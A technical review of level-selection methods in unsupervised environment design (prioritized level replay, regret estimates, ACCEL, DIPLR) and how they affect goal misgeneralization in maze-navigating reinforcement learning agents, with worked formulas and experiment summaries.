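# Selecting training levels by diversity, novelty and ensemble disagreement as well as regret

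## Level selection by regret, and levels that tell two goals apart

Unsupervised environment design is the part of reinforcement learning that deals with automatically choosing the levels an agent trains on. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error, and a level is one configuration of its training environment, such as a maze layout with its object positions. Most methods favour levels with high regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return on the level and the expected return of the agent's current behaviour. The best achievable return is usually unknown, so these methods use a regret estimate that can be computed without it.

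Selecting levels by regret can go wrong when an agent has learned a proxy goal, an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one on most training levels. Competently pursuing a proxy goal in new situations where it differs from the intended goal is called goal misgeneralization. Practice on levels where the two goals call for different behaviour would correct it, but the agent will seldom see those levels if their regret estimates are low. Several groups have supplemented regret with signals that do not come from reward, though chiefly to improve performance on unfamiliar levels. A diversity signal measures how much a level differs from the other stored levels, a novelty signal measures how unfamiliar its states and actions are to the agent, and a disagreement signal measures how much the outputs of separately initialised networks differ on it. A related approach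 uses the prediction errors of a learned model of the environment.

Selecting levels by diversity, novelty or ensemble disagreement as well as regret often improves an agent's performance on new levels. Hardly anyone has tested how it affects which goal the agent learns, so it is unclear whether these signals select the levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy when regret estimates fail to.

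Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) noted in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that nobody had studied diversity-maximising training in the context of goal misgeneralization. Most of the available experiments measure general performance. A higher score on unfamiliar mazes shows that an agent navigates better, but it is weak evidence about what the agent is navigating towards unless the test mazes put the two goals in different places.

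### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

In one of the environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a level is a 13 × 13 grid with walls, a starting square for a mouse and a square for a piece of cheese. A level generator can produce as many levels as training requires. Here it is a random procedure that puts a wall on each square with probability 25% and then places the mouse and the cheese. The agent moves the mouse up, down, left or right. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps.

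The agent's policy gives each move a probability based on what the agent observes. The only reward is 1, for reaching the cheese. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.999, reaching the cheese on the eleventh step adds 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990, to the return. A second network, the critic, learns alongside the policy to predict the return still to come from the current state.

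### Prioritized level replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced the standard way to pick levels by score. The method has to be able to return to a level the generator has already produced, but it doesn't need to control the generator. With a level buffer (a fixed-size store of levels from which training levels are drawn), the procedure runs as follows.

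1. Choose between a new level and an old one. With a fixed chance, the replay rate, the algorithm draws a level from the buffer. Otherwise it takes a fresh one from the generator.
2. Run the current policy on the level and record the trajectory of states, actions and rewards.
3. Compute a score from the trajectory and note when the level last came up.
4. Update the buffer. If there is room, a new level goes in. If the buffer is full, the algorithm finds the stored level with the lowest replay probability, the chance that a level in the buffer comes up at the next training step, and swaps it out if the newcomer has a higher score.
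5. Adjust the policy. The original method does this on new and replayed levels alike.

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues changed the last step so that their robust version, PLR⊥, updates the policy only on replayed levels. On a new level, the algorithm runs the policy, computes a score and discards the experience. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes this as using new levels "purely for evaluation".

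The argument for discarding updates on random levels models training as a game between the agent and a teacher that picks the highest-regret levels. Suppose the agent spends a fraction p of its training on the teacher's levels and the rest on random ones. At an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the lowest possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the largest and smallest returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and p is one half, that margin is 1, which is the largest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing. Dropping the updates on random levels makes p equal to 1 and removes the margin. Jiang and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the theorem does not show that training ever reaches an equilibrium.

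The change also improved performance on new levels in practice. On twenty simulated race tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, PLR⊥ reached a mean return of 534, compared with 408 for the original method, and used half as many gradient updates. The tracks contained no proxy goal, so this result is not evidence about goal misgeneralization.

Prioritized replay is still used, with various scores. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) ranks levels by the critic's prediction errors, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the regret estimates described below. All these variants only select from levels that a generator produces, so no score can bring up a kind of level the generator never makes. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) contrasts prioritized replay with PAIRED, which trains a teacher network to construct hard levels.

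### Regret and two ways to estimate it

Write V(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ. Regret is then

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

In a small maze, a shortest-path algorithm can compute the first term exactly. In most environments the term is unknown, so the score has to be estimated from the agent's own experience.

The original 2020 score did not try to measure regret. It starts from the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the critic predicted at one step and what the next step revealed:

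δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ the discount factor and V(s) the critic's prediction in state s. For each step, the score adds up the errors from that step onwards, with less weight on later ones, and takes the absolute value. It then averages these values over the episode. Jiang and colleagues expected this to pick out levels at the edge of the agent's ability, where outcomes vary and the critic is often wrong. Levels that are far too hard for the agent would score low, because steady failure is easy to predict.

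For PLR⊥ the 2021 paper moved to scores closer to regret. Positive value loss keeps the weighted sums but counts only the positive ones:

PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

T is the length of the episode, and λ is a second discount, set to 0.95 in the maze experiments. A positive sum means the episode went better than the critic predicted, so the average roughly compares what the agent can achieve on a good run with the critic's prediction. Jiang and colleagues call the estimate highly biased because both sides of the comparison depend on the current policy, which may be poor.

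The other common estimate uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. The 2021 version, called MaxMC, subtracts the critic's predictions from that record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues subtract the average return the current policy actually obtained:

estimated regret = highest return seen on the level − current return on the level

Suppose the agent has learned to run to the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is, and then meets a level with the cheese eleven steps away in another direction. It runs to the corner and stays there. Its return is 0 and the best possible return is 0.990, so the true regret is 0.990, close to the maximum. But the regret estimate uses the highest return seen on the level instead of the best possible return. If the agent has never reached the cheese on this level, the highest return seen is 0, so the estimate is also 0. On a new level,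 both returns in the estimate come from the same rollout, so the estimate is 0 unless some attempts in that rollout went better than others.

Positive value loss can miss the same level for a different reason. If the critic, like the policy, treats the corner as the prize, it predicts a high return that the agent never receives. The errors are then mostly negative, so the formula discards them, though the original absolute-value score would count them. If the critic has learned to predict failure on this level, the errors are close to zero and all three scores are low.

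How often this happens depends on how much the policy still explores. One lucky success on an earlier visit raises the highest return to, say, 0.95, and every failure after that gives a nearly correct estimate. In most, but not all, of the maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the estimate worked well enough to select the levels that mattered.

### When a level tells two goals apart

The cheese example relies on an intuition that some levels expose a proxy goal and others cannot. The formal version compares sets of policies. For a level θ, take all the policies that earn the highest possible return under the proxy goal, and all those that do so under the intended goal. The level is disambiguating if the first set is not contained in the second:

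argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊈ argmax V_intended(π; θ)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can earn less than the best possible return under the intended goal. They also define a stricter version, in which some proxy-optimal policy falls short by more than a set amount C.

The definition deliberately treats the two goals differently. On a non-disambiguating level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so the agent has no incentive from reward to abandon the proxy. Whether every policy that is optimal for the intended goal is also optimal for the proxy does not matter for training.

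In the maze, let the proxy goal pay 1 the first time the mouse steps into the top-left corner. The cases then sort out like this:

- If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other. The level is not disambiguating, however intricate its walls.
- If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach it, the level is disambiguating. A policy can satisfy the proxy by going to the corner and staying there until time runs out.
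- If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero under the intended goal, so every policy is optimal. The level is not disambiguating even though the cheese is away from the corner.

The word "can" in the definition matters in the middle case because the proxy rewards only the first visit to the corner, so a policy that goes to the corner and then wanders to the cheese is also proxy-optimal. If it reaches the cheese on step 31 instead of step 11, it receives about 0.970 instead of 0.990, a regret of only 0.02. Regret depends on the particular policy, whereas whether a level is disambiguating depends only on the level and the two goals.

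A level can also have high regret even if it doesn't tell the two goals apart. For example, a long, winding maze with the cheese in the corner may have high regret because the mouse gets lost in it, and practice there improves navigation but favours neither goal. Selecting by regret picks such levels along with those that do tell the goals apart, and selecting by novelty or diversity may do the same. This is why a method can improve performance on new mazes without changing which goal the mouse pursues.

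The base rate, α, is the share of disambiguating levels in the distribution the generator draws from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied it from 0.00001 to 0.1. With their PLR⊥ settings, a standard run of 200 million training steps evaluates roughly three million new levels. At the lowest α, only about thirty of those would be disambiguating, and each gets one evaluation to determine whether it enters the buffer.

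### From ranks to replay probabilities

Prioritized replay usually ignores the size of a score and uses only its rank. The level with the highest score has rank 1, and the replay probability of level i is

Pᵢ = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

where β is a temperature that controls how strongly the top ranks dominate. A small share of the total probability goes instead to levels in proportion to how long they have waited since their last visit, because old scores describe an old policy. The worked example below leaves this staleness term out.

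Ranks make it easy to combine signals measured in different units. Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, combine regret with a diversity signal, and Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, combine it with a novelty signal. Both use the same formula:

P = w · P_signal + (1 − w) · P_regret

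The mixing weight w applies to the non-reward signal. Li and colleagues write it as ρ, which earlier papers use for the staleness share. Teoh and colleagues write it as α and fix it at 0.5.

In a buffer of 4,096 levels, the size used in the cheese experiments, with a priority of exactly 1/rank, the priorities sum to about 8.895. The top level has a replay probability of 1/8.895, or 0.112, and the bottom one has 1/(4,096 × 8.895), or about 0.00003. If a disambiguating level ranks last by regret estimate and first on the second signal, then with w = 0.5 its replay probability is the average of these two values, about 0.056. That is about two thousand times its probability under regret alone. In a batch of 256 independently drawn levels, it would appear about fourteen times, compared with about once in 140 batches under regret alone.

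It would probably not stay in the buffer that long. When the buffer is full, the level with the lowest replay probability is the first to leave, so a low regret rank makes a level more likely to be dropped as well as less likely to be replayed. Li and colleagues and Teoh and colleagues both use the mixed probability to decide which level to drop, so a high rank on the second signal also helps keep a level in the buffer.

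These figures assume β = 1, but the maze experiments use much sharper settings. The figures also depend on how one reads the exponent, which the papers write differently. Both papers by Jiang and colleagues raise 1/rank to the power 1/β, so a small β sharpens the distribution. Teoh and colleagues raise it to the power β, and Li and colleagues write the priority as 1/rank^β, so a small β flattens the distribution if these formulas are taken literally. Li and colleagues also leave out the division by the sum. This makes no difference if both signals use the same β, because both sets of priorities then have the same sum.

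The difference is large when β is 0.3, as in the 2021 maze experiments, or 0.1, the value Abdel Sadek and colleagues used.

| Exponent on 1/rank | Ranked first | Ranked last | Last by regret, first on the second signal, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (β = 1) | 0.112 | 0.00003 | 0.056 |
| 3.33 (1/β, β = 0.3) | 0.872 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.436 |
| 10 (1/β, β = 0.1) | 0.999 | 8 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.4995 |
| 0.3 (β itself, β = 0.3) | 0.0021 | 0.00017 | 0.0011 |
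| 0.1 (β itself, β = 0.1) | 0.00050 | 0.00022 | 0.00036 |

A uniform draw would give every level a probability of 0.00024, so the ranking has little effect if the formula is read literally. Teoh and colleagues report that they kept the settings of the earlier methods and built on the same code, so their runs more likely used 1/β as the exponent than the one in the printed formula.

With an exponent of 10, a level at the bottom of the regret ranking gets almost no replay probability from its score, so nearly all of it comes from staleness. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the staleness share to 0.1, an average of 0.1/4,096, or about 0.00002, per level. A level's portion of that share grows the longer it goes without being replayed.

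A sharp temperature also means that the second signal has to rank disambiguating levels much higher for them to be sampled often. With an exponent of 1, a disambiguating level that comes tenth on the second signal and last by regret is sampled with probability 0.0056, still over twenty times the uniform rate. At 3.33 the probability is 0.0002, slightly below uniform, and at 10 it is 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The signal therefore has to put disambiguating levels at the very top, not just somewhere in the top one per cent, and nothing in the mixing formula makes that likely. For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner takes the same route through a given layout of walls wherever the cheese lies off its path, so a signal computed only from the mouse's positions and moves would give all those levels the same score.

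## Maze experiments on regret scores and goal misgeneralization

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the main direct test of whether choosing levels by regret changes the goal an agent learns. They trained agents in three kinds of maze, each with an intended goal and a proxy goal, and varied how often the generator produced levels that distinguish the two. At rates where agents trained on random levels learned the proxy goal, agents trained on high-regret levels usually learned the intended one. When regret selection failed, either the regret estimate was too low on the distinguishing levels or the generator produced too few of them. A second selection signal might compensate for a low regret estimate, but it can't select levels that the generator hasn't produced.

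### Why a high average return permits a proxy goal

Training rarely finds the best policy, so both theorems concern policies whose return is within a small margin ε of the best. Returns range from 0 to 1.

The first theorem covers standard training, which maximises average return over a fixed distribution of levels. If the base rate α is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training and still pursues the proxy goal perfectly on every level. The proof constructs one. On each disambiguating level, the policy behaves optimally for the proxy but falls short of the best intended return by more than a set amount C. On all other levels it can follow any proxy-optimal behaviour at no cost, because whatever is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal. The loss on a disambiguating level can't exceed 1, so

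average loss in training ≤ α · 1 + (1 − α) · 0 = α ≤ ε

If a share b of deployment levels are disambiguating, the same policy loses more than b · C on average in deployment. For example, if the cheese is outside the top-left corner on one training level in a thousand, a mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.001 in average training return. A training run can easily stop that far short of the optimum. If cheese positions in deployment are spread over the whole maze, the mouse loses most of its return.

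The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. The near-optimal policy that training finds depends on what the network learns most easily, which the theorem doesn't model. At α = 0, even a perfect optimiser could find a policy that pursues the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar lemma for that case: if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training setting but diverge sharply elsewhere, a training process that could output any capable agent could output one that pursues the wrong goal.

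The second theorem replaces the fixed distribution with the regret-maximising teacher described earlier, while the agent tries to minimise its worst-case regret. When the agent can see the whole maze, one policy can act optimally on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. The base rate does not appear in this bound because the teacher can pick rare levels as often as it likes. It would give the corner-running mouse levels with the cheese elsewhere, where regret is close to 1. Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every distribution of levels must be near-optimal for worst-case regret.

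The guarantee weakens to a bound of ε + δ if the teacher's levels fall short of the maximum regret by δ. If the teacher has only corner levels to choose from, the corner-running mouse has almost no regret on them, although regret of about 0.99 is possible on other levels. Then δ is about 0.99, and the bound is useless. The same happens if the teacher has high-regret levels but scores them near zero.

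When the agent cannot see which level it is in, some regret is unavoidable, and the bound loosens by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst case and in deployment. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning can then stall because the teacher keeps choosing levels on which regret can't fall any further. This problem does not arise in the mazes, because the agent observes the whole grid.

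### Three mazes with a proxy goal

The three mazes are simplified versions of environments from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), where training included no disambiguating levels. Like the first maze, Cheese in the Corner, the other two have a 13 × 13 grid, random walls and a 128-step limit.

In Cheese on a Dish, the agent is a mouse in a maze that contains cheese and a dish. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. On most training levels the two share a square. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either one, so a mouse that goes to the dish first cannot then reach the cheese. The agent observes the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids, six marking the dish and only one marking the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish grid to encourage the agent to rely on the dish.

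In Keys and Chests, a more complicated environment, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. The disambiguating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. On these levels, a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake will make long detours to collect keys it can't use. This distinction is only approximate, because in some layouts all the keys lie on the way to the chests.

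Each maze had the same range of base rates, from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. A level counts as disambiguating if the cheese is away from the corner, even if walls cut it off from the mouse, so the labels slightly overcount these levels. Walls cut off the cheese on about 7% of levels where it is placed randomly and about 18% of levels where it is in the corner, which is easier to block.

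### Random sampling, replay and editing

The baseline method, domain randomization, takes a fresh batch of levels from the generator for each update and trains on all of them. The second method is PLR⊥, the robust form of prioritized replay. The third, ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds an editing step to PLR⊥. After each replay, ACCEL makes edited copies of the replayed levels, runs the policy on the copies without training it, and stores those with high estimated regret.

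*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the editing step as exploring the neighbourhood of high-regret levels instead of relying on random sampling alone. In the maze experiments, each copy of a level gets twelve random edits. An edit adds or removes a wall or moves the mouse's starting square, and in Keys and Chests it can also move a key or a chest. In the main experiments, edits never move the cheese or the dish, or change the number of keys and chests. Edited copies of a disambiguating level are therefore nearly always disambiguating, and edited copies of a corner level are still corner levels.

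Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran both PLR⊥ and ACCEL with two regret estimates. The sampled estimate uses the highest return seen on the level. The other uses the best possible return, which an exact solver computes. In the cheese mazes this takes only a shortest-path search, but in Keys and Chests the solver checks all 21,600 orders in which the mouse could pick up three keys and open three chests. This is practical only because the mazes are small and their rules are known. The researchers included the solver to simulate a better estimator than anyone has for realistic environments.

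All methods used the same number of steps for policy updates, 200 million in the cheese mazes and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The regret methods also had to run the policy on levels just to score them, which roughly doubled the training time. A run in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes on one GPU instead of 40, and a run in Keys and Chests took about 110 instead of 60.

### What the agents learned

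A low return on disambiguating levels could mean that the agent has the wrong goal or that it is bad at mazes. To tell these apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured the return on non-disambiguating levels and the return under the proxy goal. Agents that failed in the cheese mazes still did well on both. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy return is hard to define, they measured the average number of keys the mouse carried, since a fourth key is useless in a level with three chests. The results followed the same pattern, so these failures are evidence that the agents had the wrong goal, not that they were bad at mazes.

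| Maze | Training on random levels | Training on high-regret levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Learns the proxy unless α is around 0.1 | All four combinations of method and estimate succeed at α = 0.01, some at lower rates |
| Cheese on a Dish | Succeeds from about α = 0.01 | Succeeds at some lower rates |
| Keys and Chests | Learns the proxy unless α is around 0.1 | ACCEL with the exact solver succeeds at every positive α tested; ACCEL with the sampled estimate does worse than random levels |

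ACCEL with the exact solver succeeded at every positive base rate in the two cheese mazes as well. PLR⊥ with the sampled estimate was the least reliable combination overall.

In Cheese in the Corner, a full training run on random levels covers about 1.6 million levels if each of the 256 parallel environments gets one new level per update. At α = 0.01, about 16,000 of these had the cheese away from the corner, or were at least meant to, and the mouse still learned to run to the corner.

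These thresholds are specific to the set-up. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues found that making 2% of training levels disambiguating was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. The results also depend on how the agent sees the maze. When only one grid marked the dish, even agents trained on random levels were fairly robust at small α. Adding more grids for the dish made these agents much more likely to pursue the dish, while the regret methods performed about as well as before. The share of disambiguating levels that the regret methods selected hardly changed, so the extra grids seem to affect what the agent learns from a level more than which levels are selected.

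Regret selection worked by raising the share of disambiguating levels in training. That share exceeded the base rate in every case except Keys and Chests with the sampled estimate, though it shrank as the base rate shrank. In Cheese in the Corner, random sampling needed disambiguating levels to make up about a tenth of training, while all the regret methods succeeded when such levels made up a hundredth of the generator's output. Selection therefore had roughly the same effect as a tenfold increase in the base rate, at least in this maze.

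Longer training also gives the agent more practice on rare levels, and by the first theorem it should help, because ε falls as training continues. It helped a little in Cheese on a Dish, where agents trained on random levels at α = 0.001 gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. The gains shrank at lower base rates, and 1,500 million steps on random levels did not match what most of the regret methods achieved within 200 million.

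Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent per configuration by keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and moving the cheese to each of 122 positions in turn. Agents trained with the better methods got the cheese in more positions, but even some successful agents failed at individual squares. An average return over random levels can hide these failures.

### Why ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests

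With the sampled estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than training on random levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate's use of the highest return seen in place of the best possible return. With only three chests in the maze, the agent is unlikely to open them all quickly by chance, so the highest return seen stays well below what a good policy could get.

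Suppose a mouse that hoards keys plays two levels, one with 10 keys and one with 3. On both levels, a perfect policy would open three chests, at steps 20, 40 and 60, for a return of 2.89. With 10 keys, the mouse spends most of its time collecting them and opens one chest near the end. With 3 keys, it usually opens two chests and sometimes three. The returns in this example other than 2.89 are invented for illustration.

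| | 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 keys, 10 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Highest return seen | 0.92 | 2.85 |
| Current average return | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| True regret | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| Sampled estimate | 0.02 | 0.95 |

True regret ranks the disambiguating level first by a wide margin, while the sampled estimate ranks it last. The estimate is higher on levels where the agent's results vary. A mouse that always hoards keys gets consistently poor results, so its best attempt is hardly better than its average and the estimate is low.

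In this maze, the error was worse with ACCEL than with PLR⊥, apparently because ACCEL edits levels. PLR⊥ can only keep the levels it has drawn, but ACCEL makes edited copies of whatever it replays. If the top-ranked levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so do all their copies, and these take up places in the buffer that the few disambiguating levels could fill.

Regret estimates are also poor outside Keys and Chests. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that common regret estimates correlate with the agent's success rate and not with regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also describes current estimates as insufficient for identifying the most difficult levels.

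### Levels with low scores and levels that never appear

An underscored level is one the generator has produced that gets a low regret estimate even though the agent's regret on it is high. The disambiguating levels in Keys and Chests are an example. Another signal could correct this error if it ranked those levels highly. The exact solver indicates roughly how much there is to gain, because it corrects only the score and leaves the levels and the agent unchanged. With it, ACCEL in Keys and Chests went from doing worse than random sampling to succeeding at every positive base rate.

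No replay score can fix the other kind of miss, where the generator never produces a disambiguating level. In the α = 0 runs, which isolate this case, PLR⊥ has only corner levels to score, and so does ACCEL as long as its edits don't move the cheese. The exact solver makes no difference, and neither would a diversity or novelty signal, since it would only reorder the same corner levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this further by changing what ACCEL's edits could do. They compared the version from the main experiments with three others.

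| Version of ACCEL | What the edits do | Can they create a disambiguating level at α = 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (main experiments) | Twelve edits, none of which changes the kind of level | No |
| Constant | Eleven such edits, then one that redraws the kind of level at the base rate | No |
| Binomial | Twelve edits, each with a one-in-twelve chance of redrawing the kind at the base rate | No |
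| Unrestricted | Eleven edits that keep the kind of level, then one that redraws it regardless of the base rate | Yes |

In Cheese in the Corner, the unrestricted version's last edit moves the cheese to a random square. In Keys and Chests, it makes either keys or chests scarce, with equal probability. This version filled its buffer with disambiguating levels even at α = 0, with either regret estimate. A good supply of such levels evidently made up for a poor regret score.

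The other versions show why copying matters when disambiguating levels are rare but not absent. At α = 0.001, the constant version turns 999 out of 1,000 copies of a disambiguating level back into the common kind. It did worse than the identity version, whose copies keep the cheese in place. The binomial version keeps a level's kind unchanged about 35% of the time, and it performed between the other two. With the sampled estimate in Keys and Chests, however, the binomial version did as badly as the identity version.

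At the lowest base rate, PLR⊥ would encounter about thirty disambiguating levels in a run, or one every two hundred updates. ACCEL replays more levels and generates fewer, so it would encounter only about sixteen. That was still enough with the exact solver, presumably because ACCEL can produce many similar levels from each one before the mouse masters it and its regret drops. To do the same job at such rates, a second signal has to give a disambiguating level a high score on its first and only evaluation.

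A generator can also produce too narrow a range of disambiguating levels. In another Cheese in the Corner experiment, the generator placed the cheese only within a small square region around the corner, while the test levels placed it anywhere. Agents trained on random levels did poorly whatever the size of the region. Regret selection raised the share of these disambiguating levels, but it prevented goal misgeneralization only in some cases.

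Small mazes probably understate how hard it is to supply difficult levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* argues that replay is sufficient in small environments, but that the more difficult levels become harder to find by sampling as the environment grows.

In earlier work, Langosco and colleagues reported that a more diverse training distribution may alleviate goal misgeneralization. Their result doesn't show that a diversity signal would do the same, because they changed what the generator produced, which is equivalent to raising α. A diversity signal changes only how often the agent replays existing levels.

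Even with the right levels, the reward on them also has to be correct. In the mazes it always is, because reaching the cheese always gives a reward of 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a hand-written reward function may be wrong in exactly the rare situations that distinguish the goals. More practice on those levels would then reinforce the mistake.

### Tests of scores other than regret

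In July 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted a research gap on methods that maximise diversity and on those that maximise learnability, which favour levels the agent solves some of the time. They expected such methods to help to the extent that they promote training on disambiguating levels, but did not test any.

The maze experiments included one alternative to regret, which was to choose the levels with the lowest return. A mouse that ignores the cheese gets a low return wherever the cheese is away from the corner, but every agent gets a return of zero in a maze with the cheese walled off, however much it improves. In Cheese in the Corner, these impossible mazes made up around 80% of the buffer for most base rates. The agents did not learn the intended goal, and they performed badly even on non-disambiguating levels. Selecting by regret avoids this problem because an impossible level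 has zero regret. A score that ignores reward altogether does not rule out impossible levels, unless it is mixed with a regret term that does.

No later work seems to have directly tested whether selecting levels by diversity, novelty or disagreement counters a proxy goal. The closest recent work is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which studies how training history shapes agents' goals. Brown and Young trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with a different target. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, testing 276 different pairings for 100 episodes each.

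The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. Giving each object a single score, fitted on some of the pairings, predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage, agents still somewhat favoured features they had learned to pursue in the first, even when the new target did not share them.

Brown and Young varied the targets, not the rule for choosing levels, so their results don't show which selection method is better. They do suggest that timing could matter. If an early goal is hard to dislodge, a signal that selects disambiguating levels only after the mouse has learned to run to the corner may help less than one that selects them from the start. The evidence is indirect because the second stage of their experiments rewarded a new object, whereas the reward in the cheese mazes stays the same throughout.

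## DIPLR: choosing levels whose visited states differ

Diversity Induced Prioritized Level Replay (DIPLR) adds a diversity signal to PLR⊥. It favours levels where the agent's states or actions differ from those on the other levels in the buffer. Li and colleagues tested it in three environments in 2023, and it outperformed PLR⊥ in all of them. Selecting by diversity alone did about as well as selecting by a regret estimate alone, or better. The signal takes a lot of compute to calculate, and none of the tests involved a proxy goal.

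### Why compare behaviour

A level's regret score doesn't depend on the other levels in the buffer. Suppose two mazes differ by a single wall and the agent gets lost in both. Both have high regret, so PLR⊥ replays them both, even though the agent would learn most of the same things from just one. Li and colleagues argue that a buffer ranked only by regret can fill with near-copies like these, and that the agent would generalise better if its training levels also differed from one another.

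Near-copies can be useful, though. In the cheese mazes, ACCEL coped with very low base rates of disambiguating levels, apparently because it made many edited copies of each one it found. A diversity signal would rank those copies lower.

Li and colleagues give three reasons not to compare levels by their parameters, such as the positions of the walls or the numbers that control the terrain. First, parameters don't reflect the agent's route, so a wall in a part of the maze the agent never enters counts as much as a wall across its path. Second, parameters may not fully determine a level. In BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot crosses rough ground, eight numbers control the obstacles but the terrain is still partly random, so two levels with identical numbers can be very different. Third, parameters come in different units, so someone has to decide for each environment how much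 a taller stump matters compared with an extra stair.

DIPLR instead compares what the agent does on the levels. PLR⊥ already runs the policy on each new level to estimate regret, so some of the data is already available. The comparison depends on the current policy. For example, a mouse that can't find its way out of the first room will behave the same way in every maze that starts with that room, even if the rest of the maze is different.

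### The occupancy distribution

DIPLR describes the agent's behaviour on a level by its occupancy distribution, which is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) gives the usual definition:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The discount factor γ gives early visits more weight than late ones, and the factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies add up to 1. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a mouse spends its first step on one square and every later step on a second, its occupancy is 0.1 on the first square and 0.9 on the second.

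Li and colleagues print the formula without γᵗ, so the values don't necessarily add up to 1. This hardly matters in practice, because DIPLR treats the state-action pairs in the agent's trajectories as a sample from the distribution instead of computing it.

### The Wasserstein distance

To compare two occupancy distributions, DIPLR uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the amount of probability moved, multiplied by how far it travels. In its simplest form,

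W(P, Q) = min over ψ of Σ ψ(x, y) · d(x, y)

where ψ(x, y) is the amount moved from x to y and d(x, y) is the distance between them. The plan ψ has to take exactly P(x) from each x and deliver exactly Q(y) to each y. Li and colleagues write a more general version that raises the distances to a power p and takes the p-th root of the total.

Take three cells in a row, each one step from the next, and two distributions over them:

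| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

To turn P into Q, cell 1 must lose 0.5, cell 2 must gain 0.1 and cell 3 must gain 0.4. The plan with the smallest total of amount moved times distance moves 0.1 from cell 1 to cell 2, a distance of 1, and 0.4 from cell 1 to cell 3, a distance of 2. That total is the Wasserstein distance, 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.9. Spreading the contents of every cell over all three in proportion to Q would give a total of 1.12.

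In DIPLR, state-action pairs replace the cells, so the result depends on how d compares two states. If the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, the distance mostly reflects where the agent goes. If a state is a picture of the entire maze, d also depends on walls the agent never comes near, so the distance partly reflects differences in layout.

Researchers more often compare state-action distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

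KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is infinite if P puts any probability where Q has none, because the fraction then has a zero in the denominator. This can easily matter here, since occupancy distributions from two different levels may not share a single state. Suppose the agent spends all its time in cell 1 on level A, in cell 2 on level B and in cell 3 on level C. The KL divergences from A to B and from A to C are both infinite, so they can't be used to decide which level is more like A. The Wasserstein distance from A is 1 for B and 2 for C, so B is more like A.

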